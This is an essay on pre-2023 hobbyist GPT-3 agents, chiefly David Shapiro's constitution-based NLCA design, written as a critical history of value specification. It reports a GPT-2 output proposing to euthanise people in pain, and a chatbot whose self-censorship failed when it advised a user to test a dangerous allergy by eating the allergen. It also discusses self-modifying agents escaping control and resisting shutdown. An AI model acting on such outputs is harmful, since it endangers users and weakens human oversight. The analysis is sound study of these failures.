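# Hobbyist and independent language-model agents before 2023 as tests of value specification

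## What independent builders were making between 2020 and 2022

Value specification is the task of stating what an AI system should pursue and avoid, in a form the system can act on. Researchers had mostly approached it mathematically, by writing a reward function for a system to maximise. Large language models offered another approach. From mid-2020, anyone with access to OpenAI's GPT-3 could write a goal in ordinary English and see what text the model produced in response. Over the next two and a half years, a small number of people outside the AI laboratories used GPT-3 and similar models to build small agents, which are programs that take in a situation and choose what to do. A few builders gave the agent a written statement of values, let it write out its reasoning in plain text before acting, and had it check its proposals against the statement.

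Little record of these agents survives, and most of it comes from David Shapiro, a systems engineer who built his agents in his spare time and published a lot about them. Other builders left forum posts, tweets and transcripts, but few wrote about values.

### GPT-3 and how outsiders reached it

GPT-3 is a language model. It estimates which fragment of text is likely to follow a given text, and repeats that step to produce sentences and pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced it in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For outsiders, the most important change was how a user set it a task. Earlier models usually needed fine-tuning, further training on thousands of examples of the task. GPT-3 users instead wrote an instruction or a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues. This did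 not change the model's parameters.

Because its parameters never changed in use, GPT-3 had no memory between calls (a call is one prompt and the completion the model returns). To keep a conversation going, the builder's program had to save the earlier text and paste it into the next prompt. The context window, the most text the model could handle at once, was 2,048 tokens. A token is a word fragment, about three quarters of an English word on average, so the instructions, examples, history and reply had to fit in roughly 1,500 words. A 300-word statement of values took up a fifth of that, and the program had to repeat it in every call it was meant to influence.

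OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and sold access through a programming interface (API), a general "text in, text out" service launched in private beta on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). It gave misuse as one reason for not releasing the model, because it could not foresee every use and could cut off a customer but could not recall a released model. By 22 September, it had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). Builders also had to pass a review before releasing a product to the public. OpenAI asked, among other things, how open-ended the product was. An agent that writes its own prompts would probably have been harder to get approved, although a human in the loop and a filter on the outputs counted in a builder's favour. OpenAI dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were already using the service (OpenAI, 2021).

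The cost of using GPT-3 was noticeable for a hobbyist. The Next Web reported that from October 2020 the free tier would end after 100,000 tokens or three months, and the next plan would cost $100 a month for two million tokens. That is enough for a little under a thousand calls if each one fills the context window. An agent that made five such calls for every message it answered would use up the month's allowance in about two hundred messages. According to The Decoder, Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, still cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens in 2022, until OpenAI cut its prices by up to two thirds.

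People without API access could use GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. Publishers Weekly (2020) reported that in August 2020 players could pay $10 a month for a version that ran on GPT-3, which the game's maker, Latitude, called Dragon. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on the game's own data, as its co-founder Nick Walton explained in *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*. The game's software also added and trimmed text out of the player's view. A failure in AI Dungeon was therefore weak evidence about what GPT-3 could do, and a success might have been partly due to the game.

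### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The GPT-3 of the 2020 paper was a base model, trained only to continue text. The builders often called this a "foundation" model. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) showed the difference with one prompt, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The base model produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old. The output of InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned model, described people going to the moon and taking pictures.

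The base model had not malfunctioned. On the web, a line like that one could easily belong to a list of similar lines, so continuing the list is a reasonable prediction. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, made the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was predicting "text on a random webpage."

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write good answers and to rank several of the model's answers. It then trained a second model to predict those rankings and tuned GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They still preferred InstructGPT when OpenAI added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to get it to follow instructions, so wording alone did not make GPT-3 match InstructGPT on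 this measure.

The early agents are harder to judge because "GPT-3" in a builder's write-up can mean either a base model or an instruction-tuned one. OpenAI offered an early instruction-tuned version from January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default a year later. Most of the sample outputs in Shapiro's 2021 book came from an early "instruct" model, while his public demonstration code ran on base models. When a reader of his forum thread *Now Available* (2021) asked why, he said that Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, cost a tenth as much as Davinci, and that he wanted a design that would also run on other companies' models. He added that he had no idea how OpenAI made its instruct models.

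### A small agent, step by step

Four terms describe most of what the builders did, and an invented agent can illustrate them all. Suppose someone builds an agent to answer messages for a small plumbing firm. Its *value document*, a plain-language text of goals, principles and prohibitions that an agent consults, has three sentences: "I tell customers the truth. I help them with their problem. I keep each customer's affairs private." A customer writes to ask what the plumber found next door, at number 12, last Tuesday.

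An ordinary program now assembles a prompt from the value document, the customer's message, the firm's notes on number 12 and the heading "Thoughts". The model writes that the plumber found a cracked waste pipe, that the customer is probably worried about having the same fault, and that a direct answer would help. This is *inner monologue*, text a model writes for itself before or between its outputs. Researchers call the step-by-step kind "chain of thought". The program adds these thoughts to a second prompt that asks for a reply, and the model drafts one describing the neighbour's pipe in some detail.

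In a third call, the program gives the model its draft and the value document, with a prompt to check whether the draft breaks any of the principles. The reply is yes, because the draft reveals another customer's affairs. This step is an example of *self-critique*, in which a model judges or revises its own proposed output. A fourth call requests a new draft that meets the objection. The new draft leaves out number 12 and includes an offer to inspect the customer's own pipes, and the program sends it. The whole procedure is an example of *prompt chaining*, which means feeding a model's output into further prompts so that several calls together perform a task.

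The same model, with the same parameters, wrote both the bad draft and the objection to it. Only the prompt differed. The agent's memory and values were also text, which a program moved from one prompt to the next and a person could read in full. But nothing guaranteed an objection, and if the third call had returned "no problem", the program would have sent the first draft.

### Who the builders were

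AI Dungeon had by far the most users. Lee, in *'AI Dungeon' Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*, reported more than 1.5 million, with about 150,000 new players a month. Nearly all of them came for the stories. A few experimented with the game's characters, and some found that a character solved problems better when made to work through them in steps.

Experimenters on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, used the game as an unofficial way to access GPT-3. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, Zachary Robertson got the model to add up a list of numbers by recursion, chaining calls so that each handled part of the sum. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and thought any patient reader could reproduce the result in an hour. The work involves no value document, but it is relevant here as an early, public example of prompt chaining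 by someone with no special access.

Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a volunteer group that formed in July 2020 to address the access problem by making a public copy of GPT-3. Its early members were mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid on a Discord server that anyone could join, and projects slowed when volunteers lost interest. Cloud companies lent the computing power. The group released its first GPT-Neo models on 21 March 2021 and a larger model, GPT-J-6B, that June, which EleutherAI rated about level with OpenAI's Curie. Builders could now avoid OpenAI's prices and reviews if they accepted a weaker model. EleutherAI's members mostly built models and datasets. The group was important for agents because of those models and its discussion boards, where members discussed AI safety from the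 start.

Shapiro came to GPT-3 after about a decade of amateur work on machine minds. In *Coming Soon* (2021), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, he wrote that his first attempts, in 2009, were neural networks that changed shape by simulated evolution. A later design joined many small language-processing programs around a central "stream of consciousness", but he abandoned it because he lacked an organising theory. He thought GPT-3 could plan, speculate or deduce, but only one at a time, so the remaining job was to link these abilities together. To do this, he designed the Natural Language Cognitive Architecture (NLCA), an agent design with a value document at its centre.

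Shapiro self-published the 220-page *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture* (2021) through Barnes & Noble, free as an e-book and $7.95 in paperback. The bookseller dates it 14 July 2021, but Shapiro told the forum that it was out on 5 August. His audience there was friendly but small, with 21 likes for the first announcement and 10 for the release. He judged his research code too messy to share, so he gave readers who wanted to run the agent a cleaned-up version, and he warned them that Curie was too weak for good performance.

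By late 2022 the liveliest prompt experiments were about tools. On 10 September Riley Goodside (2022) posted a prompt on Twitter that told the model it was GPT-3, could not do maths, and should write Python code for any calculation it could not do itself. Goodside pasted the code by hand into a Python interpreter and pasted the result back so the model could finish its answer. Someone replied that they had seen much the same thing done in JavaScript on the EleutherAI boards months before. Goodside agreed that the idea was not new, and thought the only novelty might be using a plain instruction instead of a fine-tuned model. Goodside warned people to run the prompt only inside a security sandbox, because it would "gladly delete your hard drive if asked." The prompt included tool use and prompt chaining but did not specify what the model should refuse to do.

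### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Brown and colleagues publish the GPT-3 paper |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens its API as a private beta |
| July 2020 | Volunteers found EleutherAI |
| August 2020 | AI Dungeon players can pay for a GPT-3 version of the game |
| 1 October 2020 | OpenAI begins charging for the API |
| January 2021 | OpenAI deploys an early instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
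| 21 March 2021 | EleutherAI releases GPT-Neo; GPT-J-6B follows in June |
| 5 August 2021 | Shapiro announces the release of his NLCA book |
| 18 November 2021 | OpenAI removes the API waitlist |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI announces InstructGPT as the API's default |
| 10 September 2022 | Goodside posts the Python prompt |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Anthropic publishes Constitutional AI, a way of training a model on its own critiques and revisions |

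### Where the builders and their critics disagree

The main point in dispute is whether the written values steered these agents. A builder would say the plumber's agent sent its second draft because of the value document. A critic would want to see the same run without the document, since an instruction-tuned model might well protect the neighbour's privacy without being told to, and a base model might stop following any document once the surrounding text began to resemble some other kind of page.

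Builders valued the inner monologue because it let a person read the agent's reasoning. Critics question its faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. People also disagree about self-critique, because a model that has just written a bad draft may not be good at spotting its flaws.

Much of the evidence from these years consists of transcripts that builders chose and posted, often without running a comparison. Such a transcript can show that a behaviour is possible, but people disagree about what else it shows. They also disagree about how relevant later controlled tests are, since researchers ran those on newer models with different prompts. Credit is disputed too. Laboratories published their own work on step-by-step prompting, written principles and self-critique in 2022, after hobbyists had tried techniques that look similar. Establishing whether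 anyone in the laboratories had learned from the hobbyists requires dates and documents.

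## The builders' case for values written in plain language

Shapiro's 2021 book contains the fullest surviving argument for giving an agent its values in ordinary English. He wanted to avoid an old problem with measurable goals. A programmer who wants a machine to reduce suffering must first define suffering as something the machine can measure, such as hospital admissions or questionnaire scores. The machine may then improve the score without helping anyone. Shapiro thought GPT-3 let a builder skip the measuring because the model could already work with the word "suffering".

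### What the model brings to the word "suffering"

His explanation starts with how such models learn. Training on hundreds of gigabytes of text first teaches a model spelling and grammar, then associations between words (king goes with queen), and later what he called conceptual embeddings, which connect monarchy to government and revolution. On this account, the model also learns what people mean by suffering, including the many forms that nobody would think to put in a definition.

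He backed this up with short demonstrations. He told the model that Lynn was a stressed-out graduate student and asked what might make her feel better. The model generated three suggestions: a massage, a walk outside and playing with her dog. He also described a woman called Sally who had spent eight hours on the couch silently watching a crime show, and the model inferred that she was depressed or anxious. When he asked whether suffering is intrinsic to life, it produced a few lines on happiness, meaning and Kierkegaard, which he generously called graduate-level. His argument requires only that the model pick out ordinary cases of suffering about as well as an ordinary reader would, and the outputs about Lynn and Sally meet that standard.

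If a language model understands ordinary language, a builder can write "reduce suffering" without defining it. The phrase will then apply even to situations the builder never imagined, and anyone who can read can check or change it. Shapiro expected English departments to suddenly become relevant to AI.

He did not think that a model that understood suffering well would therefore try to prevent it. Models, he wrote, are "agnostic", and one could just as easily ask GPT-3 how to eradicate humanity. The agent's goals therefore have to come from something other than the model's understanding of words. He also saw that other people could give an agent different goals. A government might write "Maximize the geopolitical power of my country", and a bitter individual might tell the agent to ruin a former partner's life. His case therefore rests on two separate claims, that a written document can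 direct an agent and that three particular goals are the right ones to write down, and either could be right without the other.

### The constitution

Shapiro called his value document the constitution, a name he took from governments, and compared it to scripture, especially the book of Proverbs. It is a fixed text, written in the first person, that gives the agent an identity, goals and prohibitions. He wanted it fixed because nearly everything else in the agent's prompts changes from one message to the next, and he worried about "moral drift".

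Shapiro reported that he got the best results when he wrote in the first person, and that including the agent's name helped it to identify itself in its own records. Elsewhere in the book he warned prompt writers that the model does not know it is an AI, and told them to imagine a document written by a human. Writing in the first person suits a base model because a document in which someone says who they are and what they will not do is likely to continue with that person behaving accordingly.

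The main example is an agent for a doctor's office, whose constitution is four sentences long. The first introduces the speaker as the office's AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which Shapiro meant a machine that can learn any intellectual task a person can). The second lists the goals of reducing suffering, increasing prosperity and increasing understanding. The third describes a kind, patient and empathetic personality. The fourth allows the agent to share medical knowledge but not to give a diagnosis. Below the constitution, Shapiro wrote "Given the following situation, what should I do?", described a situation in which Clare, a patient of Dr Zimmerman, has asked if her lab results indicate cancer, and repeated the question. In the model's continuation, the agent would help Clare understand the results and "determine with her doctor whether the lab results indicate cancer."

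Clare would never see that sentence, which is only used in the prompt that produces the reply. Shapiro wanted the agent to apply the constitution to every situation in this way before responding.

He thought the constitution had gently shaped the output, since the agent lets the doctor take the lead. The offer to explain could reflect the permission to share knowledge, and the doctor's involvement could reflect the ban on diagnosis. But the situation itself mentions Dr Zimmerman, so the model might have brought in the doctor without a constitution. And an agent that works out with a doctor whether a patient has cancer is taking part in a diagnosis, which a strict reader of the fourth sentence would not allow.

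For contrast, Shapiro wrote a constitution for a video-game character. Rosco is a cowboy from Iowa driving cattle south. He is heartbroken because he thinks Rose, the woman he plans to marry, is cheating on him. He does not care about anyone else and has been to jail plenty of times. In the test situation, his riding buddy John confesses that he slept with Rose while drunk. The model's output, in Rosco's voice, was that he would worry about how to get over it because he could never trust her again.

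Shapiro called this a silly example and used it to show that the method suits many kinds of agent. It does show that a constitution is primarily a description of somebody, and is only as moral as its author makes it. But it is weak evidence that the constitution steered the output, because Shapiro also changed the situation, so the outputs would have differed anyway. Rosco's jail record and indifference to other people, which ought to worry John, did not appear in the output.

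### Censorship clauses

The ban on diagnosis is an example of what Shapiro called a censorship clause, a specific rule about what the agent must not do. He compared the general goals to laws that require something (pay your taxes) and the clauses to laws that forbid something (do not stab people). His list of subjects for clauses begins with legal, medical and financial advice, which the law often reserves for licensed professionals. It also includes crime, romantic or sexual use, the care of children, and hate speech. He thought his general goals already implicitly ruled out theft and bigotry, but advised builders to consider forbidding them explicitly.

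An early version of Shapiro's rules for his chatbot, Raven, paired each ban with a permission. Raven could not offer treatment but could describe diseases and their symptoms, and could not recommend investments but could talk about the stock market. The pairing is sensible, because a ban on "medical advice" alone might stop an agent from answering any question about the body. But GPT-3 struggled with five pairs in one prompt, so Shapiro recommended a separate prompt for each.

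Raven's full constitution had the same problem. With its worked examples, it was about 700 words long, nearly half of what GPT-3 could process at once, and Shapiro judged it too complex for the model. He expected later agents to have constitutions that filled many pages and eventually many books, and to consult hundreds of thousands of rules and examples for every decision. In 2021 he had to condense his values to a few paragraphs or split them among several prompts.

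### Three goals instead of one

Shapiro called the three goals in the medical constitution Core Objective Functions. He based the first, to reduce suffering, on the credo "do no harm" and on the observation that living things, down to single cells, move away from what hurts them. A machine feels no pain, so it needs an explicit rule to share this aversion. The second, to increase prosperity, reflects the fact that living things also try to thrive. He used "prosperity" to mean safety, health and happiness as well as wealth. The third, to increase understanding, is curiosity, which he regarded as central to intelligence. It is the only goal he applied to the agent as well as to people.

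While Shapiro was experimenting with GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, the model generated the suggestion "Euthanize all humans that are in pain". He accepted that this would reduce suffering in some respects, but concluded that reducing suffering could not be the only goal, because ending all life would best achieve it.

The other two goals limit the first. Nobody can prosper if everyone is dead, so the second goal rules out extinction. The third does too, because every death leaves a curious machine with less to study. Curiosity alone could lead a machine to cut up live animals for science, as people did in the Victorian age, but the first two goals guard against that. Shapiro compared the three goals to the legs of a stool. This explains why he wanted more than one goal, but it does not show that three are enough or that these are the right three. He argued for each goal separately and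 did not compare the set with others, such as one that included honesty or consent.

The counterweights of prosperity and understanding give reasonable grounds against extinction, but weaker grounds against killing only the people in pain, as GPT-2 suggested. The survivors could still prosper, possibly with more to share. The lost chances for understanding would count against the killing, but they would be weighed against a great deal of pain. Much also depends on whose prosperity counts. The discussion under *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, a later forum post, includes the case of a prosperous, all-knowing AI in a world without people.

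Some of Shapiro's own prompts show how much was missing. At an early stage he used a separate prompt for each goal, with proposals that he had written and judged by hand as examples for the model. In the first prompt, he rejected the euthanasia proposal because the population would recover quickly and suffering would return to its previous level, which makes the killing wrong only because its effects would not last. In the third, a man called Marcus has crushed his hand, and the proposal is to operate without anaesthetic so that he learns from his mistake. Shapiro rejected it because the pain would already have taught Marcus whatever it could. He was right to reject both proposals, but his reasons were poor. They do support his point about single goals, though, since a prompt with only one goal offers little else to reason from.

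Shapiro then tried a harder subject with all three goals in one prompt. The scenario was that AI would destroy jobs, and the proposal was to preserve them through tax policy and regulation. The model predicted that this would fail on all three goals. When asked for something better, it produced a plan to invest in educating the displaced workers, with a benefit for each goal. Shapiro took this as proof that the model could reason with the three goals together. The outputs do show that it could sort a policy's effects under three headings, but its case against the first proposal is odd. One reason it gave was the suffering of people who lose their jobs, and the proposal was an attempt to save those jobs.

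### Goals as gradients

Shapiro admitted in the book that "objective function" was a bit of a misnomer. In machine learning the term means a quantity that a system makes as high or as low as it can, and he did not want his agent to maximise or minimise anything. He called the goals gradients, meaning nudges in a direction. He compared this to wanting to build wealth. Someone with that goal does not raid Fort Knox, because they also want to stay out of prison, and they are content to accumulate money without maximising it.

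This was a fair description of the agents of 2021. The program prompted the model for a suggestion, the model produced one, and the process stopped. Nothing in these agents computed an amount of suffering or searched for the action that would minimize it, so they were not much like the imagined machine that turns the universe into paperclips.

It is unclear whether the wording would restrain a more capable agent. Shapiro held that suffering should never reach zero, but "reduce suffering" sets no lower limit. Raven's constitution required every action to reduce suffering "at least a little bit", with no stopping point. The limit has to come from the other two goals, so the claim about gradients depends on the claim about counterweights. Shapiro also slipped in his own wording, giving the third goal as "maximize understanding" in several early prompts.

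### What "equally weighted" means

According to the book, the three goals have equal weight, and it is good that they will sometimes conflict. Equal weights normally require a common scale, so that a certain amount of suffering balances a certain amount of understanding. Shapiro had no such scale and did not want one, so "equal" can only mean that no goal automatically outranks another. This leaves open which goal should give way in a particular case.

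The book contains two other rules that might help, but they conflict. Raven's constitution required it to satisfy all three goals, which gives each goal a veto. In the chapter on the goals, an agent choosing between two otherwise equal options should pick the one that reduces suffering most or adds least to it, and may decide to do nothing. That puts suffering slightly ahead of the other goals. One transcript ends with Raven's output that supporting LGBT rights would fit the first two goals "but not necessarily the third." Raven should probably have withheld its support if each goal had a veto, but probably have given it under any sort of balancing.

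Clare's case becomes harder in the same way if her results do show cancer and Dr Zimmerman is away until Monday. Telling her now would increase her understanding but also her suffering, at least for the weekend, and it could raise or lower her prosperity. The three goals do not determine whether to tell her, but the censorship clause does, because it forbids a diagnosis outright, without weighing one effect against another.

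Shapiro's best answer to conflicts among his three goals was a prompt that took a proposal, with comments on it under each goal, and asked for new proposals that would satisfy all three. In his hand-written example, a five-year-old called Alexander is throwing his building blocks in frustration. Asking whether he is hungry or tired would help with suffering and prosperity but would teach him nothing. The improved proposals include talking to him about his frustration and then offering to play with him.

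Shapiro used a dilemma to show that GPT-3 could cope when the constitution forbids what the goals recommend. Karl has to take his daughter to swim practice and also pick up dinner, and the model suggested that his wife, who has a car, pick up the dinner. This is a scheduling problem that can be solved without compromising any value. Many everyday conflicts also disappear once someone thinks of a better option. When every option does badly under one of the goals, Shapiro relied on the model's judgement. That may be less rash than it sounds, since people with several values seldom have a formula for ranking them either. But it leaves the hardest decisions to whatever tendencies the model picked up in training, and Shapiro wrote the constitution because he did not trust those tendencies to be good.

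### An agent that could rewrite itself

Shapiro's boldest claim was that an agent able to change its own code would choose to keep the three goals. In his account, the agent applies the goals in all its dealings with people and stores memories of what happened. Builders use these memories to fine-tune the underlying model, so that the goals enter its parameters as well as its prompts. By the time the agent can outthink people and modify itself, it has thousands or millions of memories of applying the goals and has come to identify with them. It also has a reason to want people around, because they created it and can help with its questions about its own existence. Shapiro called the result mutualism and thought it would last "in perpetuity".

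Shapiro made a start on the fine-tuning stage, which is the most concrete. *Core Objective Functions*, a page he posted on a code-sharing site under the username daveshap, provides a file of training examples and names a version of Curie that he tuned in October 2021. A user gives the tuned model any text followed by one of the goals. In the sample, someone is confused about how to apply to college and the goal is to reduce suffering. The output describes the person's difficulty, lists possible causes such as a lack of mentors, and suggests asking teachers or hiring a coach. This kind of fine-tuning can teach a model to write about the goals, but it used prepared examples, so the model was not yet an agent learning from its own memories. A model that comments helpfully on suffering when prompted to may also have no tendency to reduce it when the prompt is about something else. The page nevertheless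 presents the goals as "the solution to the Control Problem", the problem of how people can control a machine more intelligent than they are.

Shapiro mostly wrote that he believed the later stages would happen. He could have made a better case by arguing that an agent that judges a proposed change by its present goals will usually reject one that would make it pursue those goals less. But this only protects goals the agent really has, and the dispute is over whether a paragraph in a prompt can give an agent goals.

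Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, had already examined several ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might find it useful to treat people well, keep a benevolent disposition it started with, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that these routes were insufficient, or unlikely to work without deliberate design. Shapiro was proposing deliberate design, so their conclusion does not refute him, but it bears on the parts of his argument where the design stops and he expects the agent to continue by itself. His claim that a curious machine would find people useful relies on the first route, and it holds only while the machine has no better source of knowledge.

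Shapiro was more cautious in his practical advice. He recommended waiting a while before giving such an agent full control over itself, because "we do not yet know how the system will choose to change itself." He also accepted that people, or the agent itself, might amend the constitution over time, although he had made it a fixed document to prevent drift. His advice to wait is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence that the goals would last.

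### *Benevolent by Design* and later wording

Shapiro's second book on the subject, the 170-page *Benevolent by Design*, came out on 26 February 2022. Its subtitle, *Six words to safeguard humanity*, refers to the three goals, which take six words to state. The goals had not changed since 2021, but Shapiro now gave a much more urgent reason for adopting them. He argued that nations were racing to build a machine that could outthink anyone, that no method of containment would hold it for long, and that builders should therefore make one that doesn't need containing. In the introduction, which he posted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*, he called for a machine that wants to hold itself morally accountable and will keep correcting itself indefinitely. He compared it to the best kind of dog, one that needs no leash. He made an exception for ordinary tools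 such as microwaves, because nobody wants to discuss ethics with them.

This is in tension with the censorship clauses. Shapiro wrote in 2021 that models need guardrails, and in 2022 that the best robot needs no constraints. The two positions are compatible if the clauses were a temporary measure for weak models. The first book gives some support for that reading, since it bars an agent from giving legal advice only until the agent is a licensed attorney.

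If control is bound to fail, people would be better off with a machine that does not need it, but this does not show that anyone can build one or that six words would be enough. Mistakes would also be more serious if, as Shapiro wrote, humanity gets only one shot. When he read an appalling suggestion from GPT-2, he added another goal, which a builder with only one shot could not do.

He later gave up the name as well. In another forum thread, *What is a heuristic imperative?*, he called "core objective functions" inaccurate and vague and said he was moving to "heuristic imperatives". A reader replied that "heuristic" suggests something makeshift, to be used until a proper theory arrives, and asked what suffering and prosperity were supposed to mean. The answer in a post in the forum thread *Ideas of what to do with GPT-3*, and earlier in Shapiro's first book, is that no universal definition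 is necessary because the agent can explore what the words mean for each individual. That is consistent with his starting point, that the model already has a working sense of the words. It also means that two agents with the same six words could treat the same person quite differently without either breaking a rule.

The later wording is broader. *Heuristic Imperatives*, a page from the GATO Framework, an alignment project that adopted the goals, ends each goal with "in the universe" and includes economic growth for all life forms in prosperity. It states that an AI system should follow all three goals at once and balance them as people balance their own needs. People balance their needs differently and often regret how they did so, so the comparison does not help an agent decide which goal to put first when they conflict.

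## The builders' case for agents that think and check themselves in text

A value document has no effect until a program puts it in a prompt, so a builder also has to decide when the model will see it and what to do with the model's output. One of Shapiro's earliest prompts went straight from a description of a situation to a suggested action. He soon concluded that an agent needed intermediate steps, and NLCA is largely a plan for those steps.

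He explained it with a story about a philosopher in a library with no doors or windows, only a mail slot. When letters arrive, the philosopher looks things up, makes notes and posts a reply. He also keeps a diary that never leaves the room. Answering letters represents the agent's outer loop, keeping the diary represents its inner loop, and the library represents a database that both loops share. GPT-3 retained nothing between calls, so the database had to hold everything about its past that the agent would later need.

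All of this is in English. Shapiro reasoned that written language can represent any thought or experience, so a machine could approximate any intellectual task by processing text. This argument is a little hasty, because words may be a poor way to solve a problem they can describe, such as a jigsaw puzzle. But he did not think text was the only route, and he expected other people to build machines that think in images and sounds.

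### From message to reply

The outer loop has three stages: context, corpus and output. The context is a plain-text account of what is going on. For Raven, which Shapiro ran on Discord, it was a log of the conversation, often just the last few messages. For another agent it might be an email or a written description of what a camera recorded.

The corpus corresponds to the philosopher's pile of notes, and Shapiro thought most of the intelligence was in it. Raven's program built the corpus by prompt chaining. It first had the model summarise the conversation, describe how the participants felt and state what they wanted. It then had the model generate questions about the situation, and searched the database for answers. In other prompts, the model judged the situation against the goals and prohibitions. The program collected the results in the corpus, then put the finished corpus into a final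 prompt to produce the reply. Each corpus took dozens or sometimes hundreds of prompts, and Shapiro put the cost of running the agent at over $1,000 a month.

Shapiro printed a real corpus from a conversation about nuclear fusion in China, in which he, as the user Khajit, had asked why fusion would make Chinese people healthier. The corpus contained summaries of the earlier conversation, one of which described Shapiro and his chatbot as a man and a woman discussing regional politics. It also contained two sentences of facts and some advice under each of the three goals. Under suffering, the model wrote that there was no apparent suffering, and then that Raven could ask a question to alleviate it. Under prosperity, the advice was to give information about China's fusion plans, and under understanding, to use a more specific example.

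Raven's reply began with a fact from the corpus, copied word for word, about China's lack of experience with fusion. Raven then added that success should bring plenty of clean energy and so better health, which almost exactly repeated the statement from an earlier reply that Khajit had asked about. The reply gave no example and didn't mention China's plans. The facts in the corpus clearly affected the output, but the advice under the goals made no visible difference.

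### Moral judgements before the reply

Shapiro wanted the agent to make its moral judgements before it produced any output. In his early prompts for the separate goals, the model labelled a proposed action "positive" or "negative" and then explained the label. He later merged these prompts into the constitution. In a separate censorship prompt, the model checked for risky subjects such as medicine or violence and wrote a first-person sentence about what Raven could or could not discuss.

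These judgements can conflict. In one of Shapiro's prompts, a man called Marky has his hand in a cast and wants to know what exercises he can do. The corpus first contains a note that Marky is suffering and that Raven should help by giving him exercises. It then has a warning that the subject is medical, followed by a note that Raven cannot give this advice and should refer him to a doctor or physical therapist. Both recommendations stay in the corpus, but the reply follows the second. Raven says it is sorry to hear about the hand, says it can't suggest exercises, and encourages Marky to call his doctor.

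Shapiro wrote this example by hand and put it in the output prompt for the model to imitate, so it is evidence of what he wanted Raven to do, not of what Raven did. The prohibition is meant to take priority because the model imitates an example in which it does. In a stricter design, ordinary code would have read the censorship result and blocked the reply, but in NLCA the result was more text for the model to consider. Shapiro reported that conflicting notes caused less trouble than one might think.

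Shapiro tested Raven's self-censorship in a conversation about mustard allergy. It worked at first, and Raven replied that he would need to see a doctor to get tested. When he asked if he could test himself, Raven replied that he could, by eating a food that contains mustard and waiting to see if he got any symptoms. A few messages earlier, Raven's output had compared those symptoms to anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can kill. Shapiro admitted that he had broken the safeguard. He printed the conversation without the corpus behind it, so readers cannot tell whether the check missed the danger or the last prompt overrode the check.

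A check on the finished reply, like the one in the plumber's agent, might have caught this. Shapiro's outer loop checked the situation and sometimes a proposed action, but he considered the reply "ready to go" once the moral reasoning was in the corpus. He knew that a builder could add checks at every step but advised against relying on them, because they made the agent slower and more complicated and he thought better prompts would prevent most errors.

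### Choosing what to think about

The inner loop runs without any message from outside. Shapiro first called it the "sleep service" and compared it to dreaming. The program picks a memory and reduces it to a topic, which he called a kernel. It gathers related memories and facts, has the model generate questions and guesses about them, and saves the result as a *dossier*. The outer loop can retrieve the dossier when the topic next comes up.

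In Shapiro's example, a neighbour called Bill has bought a bright orange Audi. The agent might file a question about the price and a guess that Bill is getting divorced and wants to attract a younger woman, so that it has something to talk about when it next meets him. Shapiro also suggested that searches could save time by looking at dossiers first, which would put guesses ahead of facts. Each record carried a label for its type and source so that the agent could tell guesses from facts. The label only helps if the program includes it in the next prompt and the model uses it.

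To choose a memory, the program gives each one three scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

score = recency + novelty + neglect

Recency is 1 for the newest memory and 0 for the oldest. Novelty is 1 for a memory the agent has never accessed and 0 for the one it has accessed most often. Neglect is 1 for the memory that has gone longest without access and 0 for the one the agent accessed most recently. Shapiro's example has two new memories, A and B, and B is one second older.

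| Memory | Recency | Novelty | Neglect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, never accessed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B, never accessed | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| A, after one access | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

The agent thinks about A first. A's score then falls from 3.0 to 1.9, so B, at 2.9, is next. Dossiers are not part of this selection. Over time the agent selects every memory, with a slight preference for newer ones.

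These numbers are illustrative. If novelty falls evenly with each access, A would score 0.9 after one access only if the agent had accessed another memory ten times. If the database held only A and B, A would be the most accessed memory and its novelty would drop to 0, but B would still come next. Shapiro called the formula very naïve.

The formula also does not account for what a memory is about. A fire alarm and a joke from the same second would get the same score. The three goals can affect what the agent concludes about a memory, but not which memory it picks. This was partly deliberate. Shapiro had briefly experimented with a signal for danger and decided that it could go horribly wrong, because fear drives people to violence and he wanted a machine that was comfortable with being switched off. Leaving out fear removes one motive for resisting shutdown but not all of them, since an agent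 that is off cannot pursue its goals.

Other hobbyists were more interested in the database. In November 2021, frankinstien, a member of the AI Dreams forum, described Shapiro's book and objected to storing memories in relational tables, which have fixed columns and cope badly with the variety of language. frankinstien also criticised the heavy use of timestamps because they reduce events to points in time, while people also have a sense of how long things take. The objection to tables is reasonable for a very large memory, but Shapiro had also used a document-search tool and found that most kinds of database worked. Nobody in the short thread mentioned the agent's goals or its constitution.

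### What went wrong

The failures Shapiro reported are among the most useful parts of the book, and one of them partly explains why he adopted a readable corpus. He first tried to imitate a stream of consciousness by putting thoughts into a queue where they could set off other thoughts. Their number grew exponentially, and he found it easy to end up with "spiraling thoughts". He switched to the corpus, a single document that the program assembles in order.

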